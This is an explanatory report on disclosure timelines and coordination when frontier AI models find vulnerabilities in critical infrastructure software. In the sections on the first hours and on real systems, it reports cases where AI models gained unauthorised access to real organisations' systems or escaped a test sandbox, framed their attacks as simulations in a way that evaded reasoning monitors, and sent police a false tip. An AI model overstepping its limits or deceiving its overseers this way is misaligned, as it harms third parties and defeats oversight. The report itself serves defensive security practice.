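# Disclosure timelines when frontier AI models discover flaws in critical infrastructure

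## What a disclosure timeline is and why AI-found flaws strain it

A disclosure timeline is the schedule on which someone who has found a vulnerability (a flaw in software, hardware or a protocol that an attacker could use to do harm) tells other people about it. Usually the finder first tells the people who can fix the flaw, in private, and the public learns of it later, on a date that everyone involved knows from the start. Security researchers developed this practice over decades when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person a lot of work. In 2026, frontier AI models (the most capable ones) began finding such flaws by the thousand. Some are in software that power grids and banks rely on, and the laboratories running the models now have to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how long to keep the flaws secret.

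In the spring of 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, on open-source code. The code included wolfSSL, a library (ready-made code that programmers build into their own products) that encrypts connections and checks who is at the other end. Billions of devices contain it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its users include the smart grid, carmakers and aviation, according to Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*. The model found a way to forge the certificates that machines use to prove their identity to each other. A bank's customers could have landed on a fake site that looked genuine. Substation equipment that used the library to decide which machines to trust could have had the same weakness, depending on how its maker had set the library up.

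Anthropic was the finder here, the party that discovers the vulnerability. The company wolfSSL was the vendor, which makes the product and can fix it. It was also the maintainer, the usual term for whoever looks after an open-source project. The banks and utilities that run devices containing the wolfSSL library are operators. They cannot fix the library, but their systems stay open to attack until they install the fixed version. Some cases also need a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between the other parties. One is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in the United States, which has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

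On 30 March 2026 wolfSSL reserved a CVE identifier for the flaw, CVE-2026-5194. Each vulnerability gets its own catalogue number of this kind, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Until wolfSSL had a fix, the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix. The embargo, the period in which those who know of a flaw agree not to make it public, ended when wolfSSL released the fix in version 5.9.1 on 8 April and the catalogue entry appeared on 9 April, the date given in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026). Then came the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users. Anthropic was still withholding its full technical analysis on 22 May, more than six weeks after the fix.

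### The life of a flaw

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides the process into phases adapted from an international standard: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. For questions of timing, it helps to think instead of the dates on which someone's position changes. Someone finds the flaw, confirms that it is real, and reports it. The vendor releases a fix, operators install it, and at some point the details become public. CERT/CC puts validation after reporting because vendors and coordinators check the reports they receive. An AI laboratory also has to check before reporting, because some of a model's findings are wrong.

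| Interval | Who knows of the flaw | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Found to confirmed | The finder, who cannot yet be sure it is real | Every operator of the software, from anyone who has found the flaw independently |
| Confirmed to reported | The finder | Every operator; nobody who could write a fix has started work |
| Reported to fixed (the embargo) | The finder, the vendor or maintainer, perhaps a coordinator | Every operator, with the added danger of a leak |
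| Fixed to installed (the patch gap) | Anyone who studies the fix | Operators without the update, now also from attackers who work backwards from the fix |
| After publication of the details | Everyone | Operators without the update, from attackers who could never have found the flaw themselves |

An operator is at risk in every row until it installs the fix. The rows differ in how many people could carry out an attack, and most disputes over timelines are about whether that number grows faster than operators install fixes.

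The last steps do not always follow the order in the table. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix and then waits 30 days before publishing the details. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases its fix on day 47 and Project Zero publishes on day 77, whether or not users have installed the fix. If a vendor has no fix on day 90 and has not firmly promised one within two weeks, Project Zero publishes immediately, leaving users with a public zero-day that they can only work around.

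Users can also remain exposed after a flaw is fixed. Project Zero (2019) treats a public source code change as roughly equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody has labelled it a security fix, because attackers read such changes and quickly reconstruct the flaw. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a component's supplier has a fix ready, but the companies that use the component in their products have not yet passed it on. A utility with wolfSSL inside a sealed controller would usually have to wait for the controller's manufacturer. wolfSSL says it fixes a reported flaw in 36 hours on average. At that speed, nearly all of the remaining exposure lies further down the supply chain, where neither the finder nor wolfSSL has much control.

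### How deadlines arose

The oldest argument in the field is over whether to publish flaws at all. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, often including working attack code, and sometimes without warning the vendor. Its defenders say this lets customers protect themselves and demand better products, and lets other researchers check the claim. Supporters of private reporting hope to reduce attacks by limiting knowledge of the flaw to the vendor and perhaps its customers. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* accepts that this can work where the vendor can reach every customer, which is often impractical for open-source or very widespread software. CERT/CC also notes that data on the results of total secrecy are hard to find. Most of the field has settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder first privately tells those who can fix the flaw,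 then tells the public on an announced schedule.

The schedule took time to establish. In October 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that CERT/CC would publish the vulnerabilities it received 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses that limit. CERT/CC reasons that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter limit would not make the fix come sooner. In its experience, waiting indefinitely fails too, because frustrated finders end up publishing on their own to force the vendor to act. The policy has always had exceptions, and two matter a great deal for infrastructure. Active exploitation, meaning that attackers are already using the flaw against real systems, generally shortens the wait, while a flaw whose repair requires a change to a technical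 standard lengthens it.

Google launched Project Zero in July 2014, planning to report flaws only to the vendor and publish them after the fix, according to Virus Bulletin's *Google's Project Zero to hunt for zero-days* (2014). The team set a limit of 90 days. Its researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade, and many fixes had taken more than six months while others never came. Early in 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and a senior Microsoft manager objected publicly, as Communications of the ACM reported. That February Google (2015) added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix already scheduled and extended the 90-day rule to the rest of the company. At the time, CERT/CC allowed 45 days and ZDI, another disclosure programme, allowed 120, and Google called its own limit "middle-of-the-road". Another 30 days were added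 later, when Willis (2021) separated the time a vendor needs to build a fix from the time users need to install it.

By July 2025 vendors had fixed, on time, 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero had reported under a deadline. This is good evidence that vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but weaker evidence that they would do so for everybody, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those from finders who set no deadline. Over the same period, ISO/IEC published formal standards for vendors. Standard 29147 covers how a vendor should receive reports and tell users about fixes (ISO/IEC, 2018), and standard 30111 covers the work in between (ISO/IEC, 2019). Earlier editions divided the subject the same way (ISO/IEC, 2013; ISO/IEC, 2014). These editions all address vendors, but ISO/IEC's draft third edition of 30111 would apply to anyone involved in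 handling vulnerabilities, which would seem to include an AI laboratory.

### Who can fix infrastructure and who suffers

In 2001, the US Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The government sorts these into 16 sectors, and private companies own much of what is in them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates their protection, is now shifting its focus from whole sectors to the particular systems whose disruption would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. The narrower approach is probably more useful for disclosure, because knowing that a flaw affects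 "the energy sector" does not tell a finder whom to call.

In these systems, the party able to repair a flaw is rarely the one that suffers from it. In the forged-certificate case, wolfSSL could correct the code, but only the manufacturer of a grid controller could put the correction into its product. The utility could only install what the manufacturer sent, and if an attack had come first, the households that lost electricity would have had no part in any of these decisions. Operators also often cannot judge the danger themselves. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told an industry conference that the agency wants to spare them from needing expert knowledge of every product they run. Some equipment has no one left to fix it. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article in which Melissa Hathaway lists unsupported older systems among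 the growing risks.

The vendor pays to write the fix and the operator pays for testing and downtime, while much of the benefit goes to the public. A disclosure deadline is meant to correct part of this by making delay embarrassing for the vendor. It works less well on an operator, which may not know about the deadline. If the vendor misses it, the operator's systems are left exposed. An argument for deadlines that holds for web browsers, which can update themselves within days, therefore needs to be tested separately before anyone applies it to substations.

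### Four kinds of finding

Much depends on where the flaw is, and four cases need separate treatment.

- A flaw in open-source code, as with wolfSSL. The maintainers can fix it, and they are often volunteers. Copies of the code sit inside products whose makers the maintainers may never have heard of, so there is no complete list of people to warn. Releasing the fix also gives the flaw away, because anyone can read the changed code.
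- A flaw in a commercial product, such as Windows or the control software that a manufacturer sells to utilities. In most cases only the vendor can change the code. It often knows its customers, which makes a private warning at least possible. The finder may need permission to look in the first place: Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed-source software only where the company has authorisation for the research.
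- A flaw in one operator's live system, for instance a badly configured server at a single water utility. The operator can usually fix it without help, and nobody else has anything to install. Publishing the details would do little for other defenders, and the 90-day machinery has hardly any purpose here. What matters is reaching the right person quickly. For websites of the US government, CERT/CC forwards reports to CISA.
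- A flaw in a protocol or standard, the shared rules by which different companies' devices communicate. A product can follow the rules perfectly and be vulnerable for that reason. The standards body may have to change the rules, then each vendor its products, then each operator its equipment. KNX, a protocol for controlling equipment in buildings, shows how long such a flaw can stay relevant. Its CVE identifier dates from 2023, and CISA added it to the catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack in July 2026, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026).

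A single finding can move between these cases. A model probing one bank's server may find that the weakness lies in a library used by thousands of other organisations, which changes who needs to know.

### What AI changes

AI finds flaws much faster and in far greater numbers, and it lets more people find them. Anthropic recalls that while its staff were validating and submitting one flaw in the Firefox browser, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 fixes. The number of fixes is low partly because some reports were only days old and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but maintainers have also told the company that they cannot keep up, and a few have asked it to slow down. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, summarised by *Policy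 Pulse*, models that anyone can download were by July 2026 about as good at cyber tasks as the closed models of four to five months earlier. If many parties can find the same flaw, a long embargo protects operators less, which is a reason to disclose earlier, but overloaded maintainers need more time to write fixes. Anthropic is shortening its 90-day limit to 30 or 45 days for flaws it reports from January 2027. It also says it will pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, which means some confirmed flaws will wait before their disclosure period starts.

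## The first hours: confirming the finding and limiting who knows

A disclosure period starts when the finder sends its first report. Before then, the model may still be running, people with no need to know may be able to read its output, and the flaw may turn out not to exist.

### Stopping the run and reproducing the flaw

If there is any sign that the model has reached a live system, someone has to stop the run before doing anything else. The laboratory cannot leave this to the model. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so staff had time to step in. One model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

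Anthropic now has monitors that block actions as they happen, and it reports that they catch this behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because that reasoning described everything as a simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company also monitors its internal runs of the model, which it released in September 2026, and that the system alerts staff who can stop the work.

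The transcript, the full log of what the model did, also needs protection. It can contain a working attack, which makes it at least as useful to a thief as the report the vendor eventually gets. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) routes outgoing reports through a dedicated mailing list with restricted access. Neither that policy nor Anthropic's has a rule for transcripts, which seems to be a gap.

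Then someone has to reproduce the flaw on the version that people use. When OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra to attack a widely used browser, the model succeeded after 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts found that the test copy lacked some of the real product's protections. The model needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Irregular, a security company that tested the same model for OpenAI, switched off one of the browser's protective layers in its own test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* therefore notes that the browser flaw it describes would not be enough to take over an ordinary installation. If a report leaves out such conditions, the vendor and later its customers can mistake the flaw for an emergency.

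### Who reviews a finding

Anthropic and OpenAI both have people check a model's findings. Anthropic promises that each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed, and it labels reports that began with AI. Six outside security firms do much of this work. They reproduce the issue, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report. OpenAI reviews findings in-house. A security engineer checks any finding from an automated system, and if an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer checks it.

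Of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent by 2 November 2026, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without the firms' independent check, and the company warns that these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic does not say how many of the 3,225 its own staff had reviewed.

Using outside firms provides an independent check on the laboratory's findings, but it also means more people know about an unfixed flaw. OpenAI's arrangement keeps the group smaller, but its policy doesn't provide for an outside check. The independent check is probably worth the extra exposure for thousands of ordinary bugs, but a small group looks safer for one severe flaw in a grid controller, as long as somebody in it knows the equipment. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected product, and brings in other internal teams if it does. This is sensible, though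 it lets OpenAI protect its own systems before other users have heard about the flaw.

Human review also takes time, and operators bear the risk while they wait. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real bugs it has not had the capacity to report.

### Two accuracy figures

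Those 6,009 confirmed findings were 94.2% of the 6,376 that the firms had reviewed. The share was much lower in one report on curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the report, from Anthropic's Mythos model, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. He and the project's security team spent several hours on the list and accepted one, of low severity. They judged three to be false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and called the last "just a bug".

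The two figures measure different things. The firms' figure is the share of reviewed findings that turned out to be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates of known flaws and "won't fix" findings, which are real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because nobody could normally reach the faulty code. The share excludes the roughly 31,600 candidates the firms had not reviewed. Curl's team counted only findings that it would publicly announce as vulnerabilities in curl.

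Five findings are also too few to give a rate. A better sample arrived on 5 November, when Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities through OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects that sign up for it. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's initial verdicts:

| Curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all of low severity) | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
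| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

By curl's standard, Claude was right 11% of the time. Yet 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to a real problem, close to the firms' 94.2%, so most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of success. Curl is also a hard test, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes there and the project had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. But strict standards can't explain the whole gap, since about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 were "just a bug", against 80% of this batch. Claude does seem too ready to call a bug a vulnerability, though *Policy Pulse* overstated the problem when it extrapolated from the first five findings to "an 80% invalid rate at scale".

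For a maintainer planning repairs, the higher figure is more useful, since most of these bugs need fixing. But an ordinary bug needs no embargo, and operators should not have to rush out an emergency update for it. Maintainers also have a say in how long a report stays secret. Under a new curl policy, Stenberg posted all 45 reports as public issues over several days so that anyone could help with them. That was reasonable for flaws this minor, but a laboratory with a more serious flaw to report should check the maintainer's policy before sending it.

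### Severity and duplicates

Severity affects how quickly everyone else has to act, and from January 2027 it will also decide which of Anthropic's two standard disclosure limits applies. Anthropic reports that Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. But of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%, and lowered most of the others to high. They also rated 19 findings critical that Claude had rated lower, including three it had rated low. Reviewers who work through Claude's list from the top will reach those three last.

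The 88.0% also makes Claude look more accurate than it is, because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. An early count by Anthropic included findings that had failed review. Of the 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 62.4% at that level. Maintainers are even stricter than the reviewers. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3% (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

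Anthropic's policy is usually to defer to the maintainer, which makes sense when the maintainer knows how people use the code. But a maintainer who does not know that substation equipment contains the code may rate a flaw too low, so a finder who knows about such a use should mention it in the report.

Finders should check for duplicates just before sending the report, even if someone has already checked, because other people keep finding and fixing the same flaws. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one earlier case, according to Garrity, the security company AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic also finds some flaws more than once, and its total of reported flaws was lower in November than in October because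 many turned out to be duplicates of its own findings.

### Proving the date without revealing the flaw

A finder should write down when it found, confirmed and reported each flaw. At OpenAI, a security program manager keeps the disclosure records. Outsiders cannot check private records, so Anthropic also keeps a public ledger that commits it to a finding without revealing the details.

Anthropic writes the finding up as a document, *m*, and puts it through a standard function called SHA-3-512, which turns a text of any length into a string of 128 characters:

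*h* = SHA-3-512(*m*)

The result, *h*, is called a hash. The same document always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the hash, or to write a second document that has the same hash. Anthropic publishes *h* while the flaw is still secret and *m* after the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then run *m* through the function and check whether the result matches *h*.

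The document includes the project's name, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a separate hash of the attack code. This detail helps keep the entry secret because nobody can guess a whole technical report word for word. If Anthropic hashed only the project's name, an attacker could try every well-known project until one matched.

Anthropic reveals each finding in stages. Until the maintainer has the report, the public sees only the hash and a commitment date. Once the report has gone out, Anthropic adds the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date to the ledger. It withholds the project's name and the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends, when it normally publishes the document too. Anthropic never removes a hash, and if it withdraws a finding, it marks the entry instead of deleting it.

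A matching hash proves that Anthropic had exactly this description by the time the hash appeared in public, and has not changed it since. It does not prove that the flaw is real, that Anthropic found it first, or that the date printed beside the hash is correct. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. According to Garrity, the ledger had received only two bulk updates in its first months, so an outsider's estimate of an entry's date could be off by weeks. The ledger is also far from complete. In November it had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidates.

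The ledger has still let outsiders check on Anthropic. In June, Garrity could count ten findings that had passed the company's 90-day limit without being revealed. He later doubted the accuracy rate that Anthropic was then reporting, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This argument is weaker, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to the document changes its hash, so many withdrawals may have nothing to do with false findings.

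### When someone else runs the test

The disclosure policies of Anthropic and OpenAI cover flaws that the company itself discovers, but not flaws that an outside evaluator finds by running the company's model. In practice, the evaluator has handled disclosure of those flaws. Irregular says it is disclosing all the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found in its tests. The flaws affected widely used software and mobile devices, and Irregular has left the technical details out of its public account. This arrangement is sensible because the evaluator has the test set-up and can answer the vendor's questions.

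The laboratory will usually learn something about the finding too. OpenAI, for example, described some of Irregular's findings in general terms in its system card. A laboratory has good reason to want to know, since a model that finds a flaw for one tester could find it for a customer, and the laboratory may need to strengthen its safeguards before release. It can decide whether to do so without seeing the working attack, so the evaluator has little reason to share it.

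Confidentiality terms could delay a warning to the vendor, leaving its customers exposed, if an evaluator needs the laboratory's permission to discuss any results. Terms can be much broader. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation that is investigating the four incidents, runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR wide access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information with it. But the investigation concerns past events, and Anthropic's description does not mention whether METR could warn a vendor about a flaw it found. A contract could settle this before testing starts by naming the party that reports and allowing the other to report if the first has not done so within a few days.

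Government institutes also run these tests. *Policy Pulse* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven frontier models in late July 2026, and that some took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and reported the incident itself on 4 August. An institute like this can probably reach its national cyber agency faster than a company can. But other parts of the same government may want an unfixed flaw for their own use, so a vendor may reasonably ask who else has seen the report.

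### The zero-days GPT-6 Astra found

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a laboratory can make public while a flaw is still unfixed. To see whether the model could attack flaws it had not met in training, OpenAI built a test from 20 recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. During the test, the model found and used in its attacks two flaws nobody had told it about. OpenAI announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), adding that it was "in the process of disclosing" both to the maintainers. The system card repeated this two days later.

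OpenAI did not name the affected software or give the dates on which it found, confirmed and reported the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether the maintainers heard within hours or weeks. The announcement also revealed more than it needed to, because OpenAI had described the test and a reader could make a good guess at where to look. The same evidence of the model's abilities would have been just as persuasive after a fix.

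OpenAI handled its tests on the browser and an operating system more carefully. It had the model write vulnerability reports and patches, "promptly disclosed" the findings to the maintainers, and withheld the product names and details of how the attacks worked.

Another test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges, and all but one of its vulnerabilities were zero-days still going through disclosure when OpenAI published the system card. GPT-6 Astra solved ten of the challenges and an earlier model solved one. Each success leaves a transcript containing a working attack, which someone then has to protect. The flaws make a good test because they aren't public, so no model can have read about them, but that also makes a leak dangerous. Waiting for the fixes would be safer, but the flaws would then be less useful as a test.

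### When the model has entered a real system

If a model finds a flaw during a test and also breaks into a real organisation, the vendor has a flaw to fix and the organisation has an incident to deal with, so each needs a separate message. In the case OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, its models used a zero-day to leave an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The maker of the vulnerable software needed a vulnerability report, which could stay under embargo. Hugging Face needed to know straight away who had been in its systems and what they had touched, since withholding that would have protected nobody.

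In several other cases the affected party heard much later.

| Model | Event | Laboratory identified it | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By September |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model (three incidents) | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (false tip to police) | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October |

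Anthropic found the three incidents in the middle row because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reading transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. They identified all three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts, so the January incident was not found until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

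Anthropic told the organisations about the three incidents three days after learning of them. It had taken about three months to discover the earliest incident and around seven months to discover the one in January. A shorter deadline for notifying victims would have saved a few days at most. Monitoring the tests as they ran could have saved months, and Anthropic has acknowledged that monitoring would have helped. Laboratories also can't count on victims to notice. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI traced the activity to its own test, which took roughly a week from the models' escape, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. But neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had detected anything.

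On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October. Detectives could have spent those 81 days on a false lead. The tip involved no break-in and no flaw for a vendor to fix, so a disclosure policy written for software flaws would not have required anyone to warn the police. A utility that received a false fault report from a model would be in much the same position.

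Early notices will sometimes contain mistakes. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its first account had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Anthropic was still right not to wait, because the affected organisations needed to know which systems the model had entered, when, and what it had taken, and none of that depended on the model's reasons. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation.

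## Deciding who is told first

A finder that has confirmed a flaw usually tells the vendor or maintainer before anyone else. OpenAI sends its first report privately, preferably to the vendor's security email address or through GitHub's private reporting, and by default keeps it off public bug trackers. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) also starts with telling the vendor. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, wrote it for flaws that affect several companies at once. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% published everything straight away.

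### Why the fixer comes first

Telling the vendor starts work on the fix, which usually nobody else can do. Telling other people as well makes a leak more likely. That risk worried a working group on multi-vendor flaws that met in 2015 under NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, with members from Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CERT/CC. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose each of *n* recipients has the same chance, *p*, of leaking the flaw before the fix is ready, and that one recipient's leak has no bearing on another's. The chance that the secret holds is then

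(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the flaw, the probability that it stays secret is 99% with one recipient, 90% with ten, 61% with fifty and 13% with two hundred. The 1% is illustrative, and real recipients differ greatly in how careful they are. But a finder who would trust any one of fifty companies with the flaw still has good reason not to tell all fifty.

The group's draft, NTIA (2015), distinguishes embargoes that hold from those that leak publicly and those that leak silently, so that attackers know of the flaw while defenders still believe it is secret. The group considered a silent leak worse than a public one, presumably because defenders keep waiting when they should act. It also suspected that embargoes hold less often than people assume. Hackers had already targeted vendor-sec, a private mailing list where software suppliers discussed flaws.

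The argument for telling only the vendor is weaker when operators can protect themselves without a fix, for instance by disconnecting a device from the internet. FIRST encourages vendors to offer such workarounds even if they make the product work less well. Telling only the vendor also depends on the vendor responding. OpenAI reserves the right to tell national response teams, CISA or similar bodies about a flaw without the vendor's consent, "in addition to, or instead of" the vendor. OpenAI doesn't say when it would do this, so a vendor can't know how long it may stay silent before OpenAI contacts one of these bodies.

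### Testing the default on four kinds of finding

The default of telling the vendor first works best for a commercial product, whose vendor can send customers a workaround while it prepares the fix. It fails if the vendor has gone out of business, no longer supports the product, or doesn't reply. FIRST recommends using a coordinator when a finder has trouble reaching a vendor, and telling a coordinator is also better than telling the vendor's customers. A coordinator may have contacts that the finder lacks and can check the finding independently if the vendor disputes it.

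With open-source code, the maintainer is still told first, but the fix then has to reach the companies that build the code into their products, which FIRST calls downstream vendors. The maintainers of OpenSSL, an encryption library, fixed one flaw in June 2015 without recognising that it was a vulnerability, and it received a CVE identifier only in May 2016. Until then, downstream vendors that copied over only the labelled security fixes, instead of taking the whole new version, remained vulnerable. An AI laboratory that reports a flaw in a library like wolfSSL should therefore make sure that the fix carries a CVE identifier and ask the maintainer whether a coordinator can alert downstream vendors before the fix becomes public.

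When a flaw is in one operator's live system, such as a badly configured server, the finder should tell the operator first, because its staff can usually fix it. The finder needs to tell the server's manufacturer as well only if the product caused the problem, for example by shipping with an unsafe setting. In that case, other operators probably have the same weakness.

The default works worst for flaws in a protocol or standard, because no single vendor can fix them. FIRST calls companies that have each built their own version of the protocol "peer vendors", and if one publishes a fix, it may reveal the flaw in all the others' versions. FIRST gives two examples of peers failing to act together. The first is httpoxy, a flaw in how web servers pass information to programs. It was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered many times, but nobody investigated how widely it applied until an attack appeared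 in 2016, when it received 14 separate CVE identifiers. The other is a weakness in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. One DNS program included a defence in 1999, but many others lacked it until 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack.

People had discussed the DNS defence on public mailing lists during those years, so the other developers had the information but didn't act on it. A coordinator for a protocol flaw in grid equipment therefore has to find every affected vendor, get each one to confirm that it is working on a fix, and agree a date with all of them, as well as forwarding the report.

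### Coordinating many vendors

FIRST recommends that when several coordinators are involved in such a case, they choose one to lead. All vendors should use the same CVE identifier for the same flaw in unmodified code, so that a customer with equipment from three manufacturers can tell that it has one problem. Vendors should also know their suppliers and downstream customers before an emergency. FIRST recommends "a reasonable embargo period" without giving a number of days. This avoids a limit that suits browsers but not substations, though it leaves each group of vendors to argue about the date.

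That argument usually favours the slowest vendor. The NTIA group noted that a company with a finished fix is under pressure to withhold it until the others are ready, because it fears exclusion from the next embargo if it protects its customers early. At least one vendor, OpenBSD, refused to wait for embargoes. The group suggested that whoever runs an embargo write down the criteria for inclusion and possibly publish them. This would particularly help in infrastructure, where a small manufacturer of pump controllers might otherwise learn only afterwards that its larger competitors had months to prepare.

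FIRST also describes a kind of warning in which a vendor or finder announces the affected product, the worst that could happen and the date of the fix, but leaves out the type of flaw and the changed code. On 28 April 2016 the OpenSSL project announced that it would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May. Oracle makes a similar announcement five days before its quarterly updates. A utility could use the days before the fix to find out where it runs the product and to schedule staff.

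This kind of notice is riskier now than in 2016. An attacker can use the product's name and the worst-case effect to decide where to point an AI model, and five days could be enough for the model to find the flaw. For software in power stations or payment systems, sending the notice privately to the operators who need it would be safer, and some sectors already have an organisation that can do so.

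### What sector bodies can pass on

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects security information for one industry and distributes it to members. The electricity industry in North America has the E-ISAC, which NERC, the regulator for grid reliability, has operated since 1999. Its chief executive told the US Congress that it serves more than 1,900 member and partner organisations and that its members account for over 85% of the continent's electricity meters (Ball, 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*). It keeps watch around the clock and can issue an urgent bulletin within hours of a major event. Its programme for manufacturers and security firms had 22 members in December 2025. Through this programme, a laboratory's finding could reach both the maker of a device and the utilities that use it.

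NERC can fine utilities for breaking its security standards, so a utility might hesitate to report a weakness to the E-ISAC, which is part of NERC. The E-ISAC deals with this by keeping its staff separate from enforcement and accepting anonymous reports. Some NERC alerts also require utilities to report their progress in protecting themselves, whereas the sender of most disclosure notices doesn't know whether anyone acted. NERC issued one of these alerts for a flaw in Log4j, a very widely used open-source component.

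Finance has FS-ISAC, which provides its members with alerts, briefings, calls and crisis support. Like the E-ISAC, it depends on members trusting each other with sensitive reports. Both industries use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that senders use to tell recipients how widely they may share information. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines the labels, and CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains how they apply to an ISAC.

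| Label | Who may see the information | What an ISAC may do with a report sent to it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | Nothing further |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation | Keep it among its staff, unless the sender agrees to more |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Pass it to members |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Pass it to members, who may share it with their peers |
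| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

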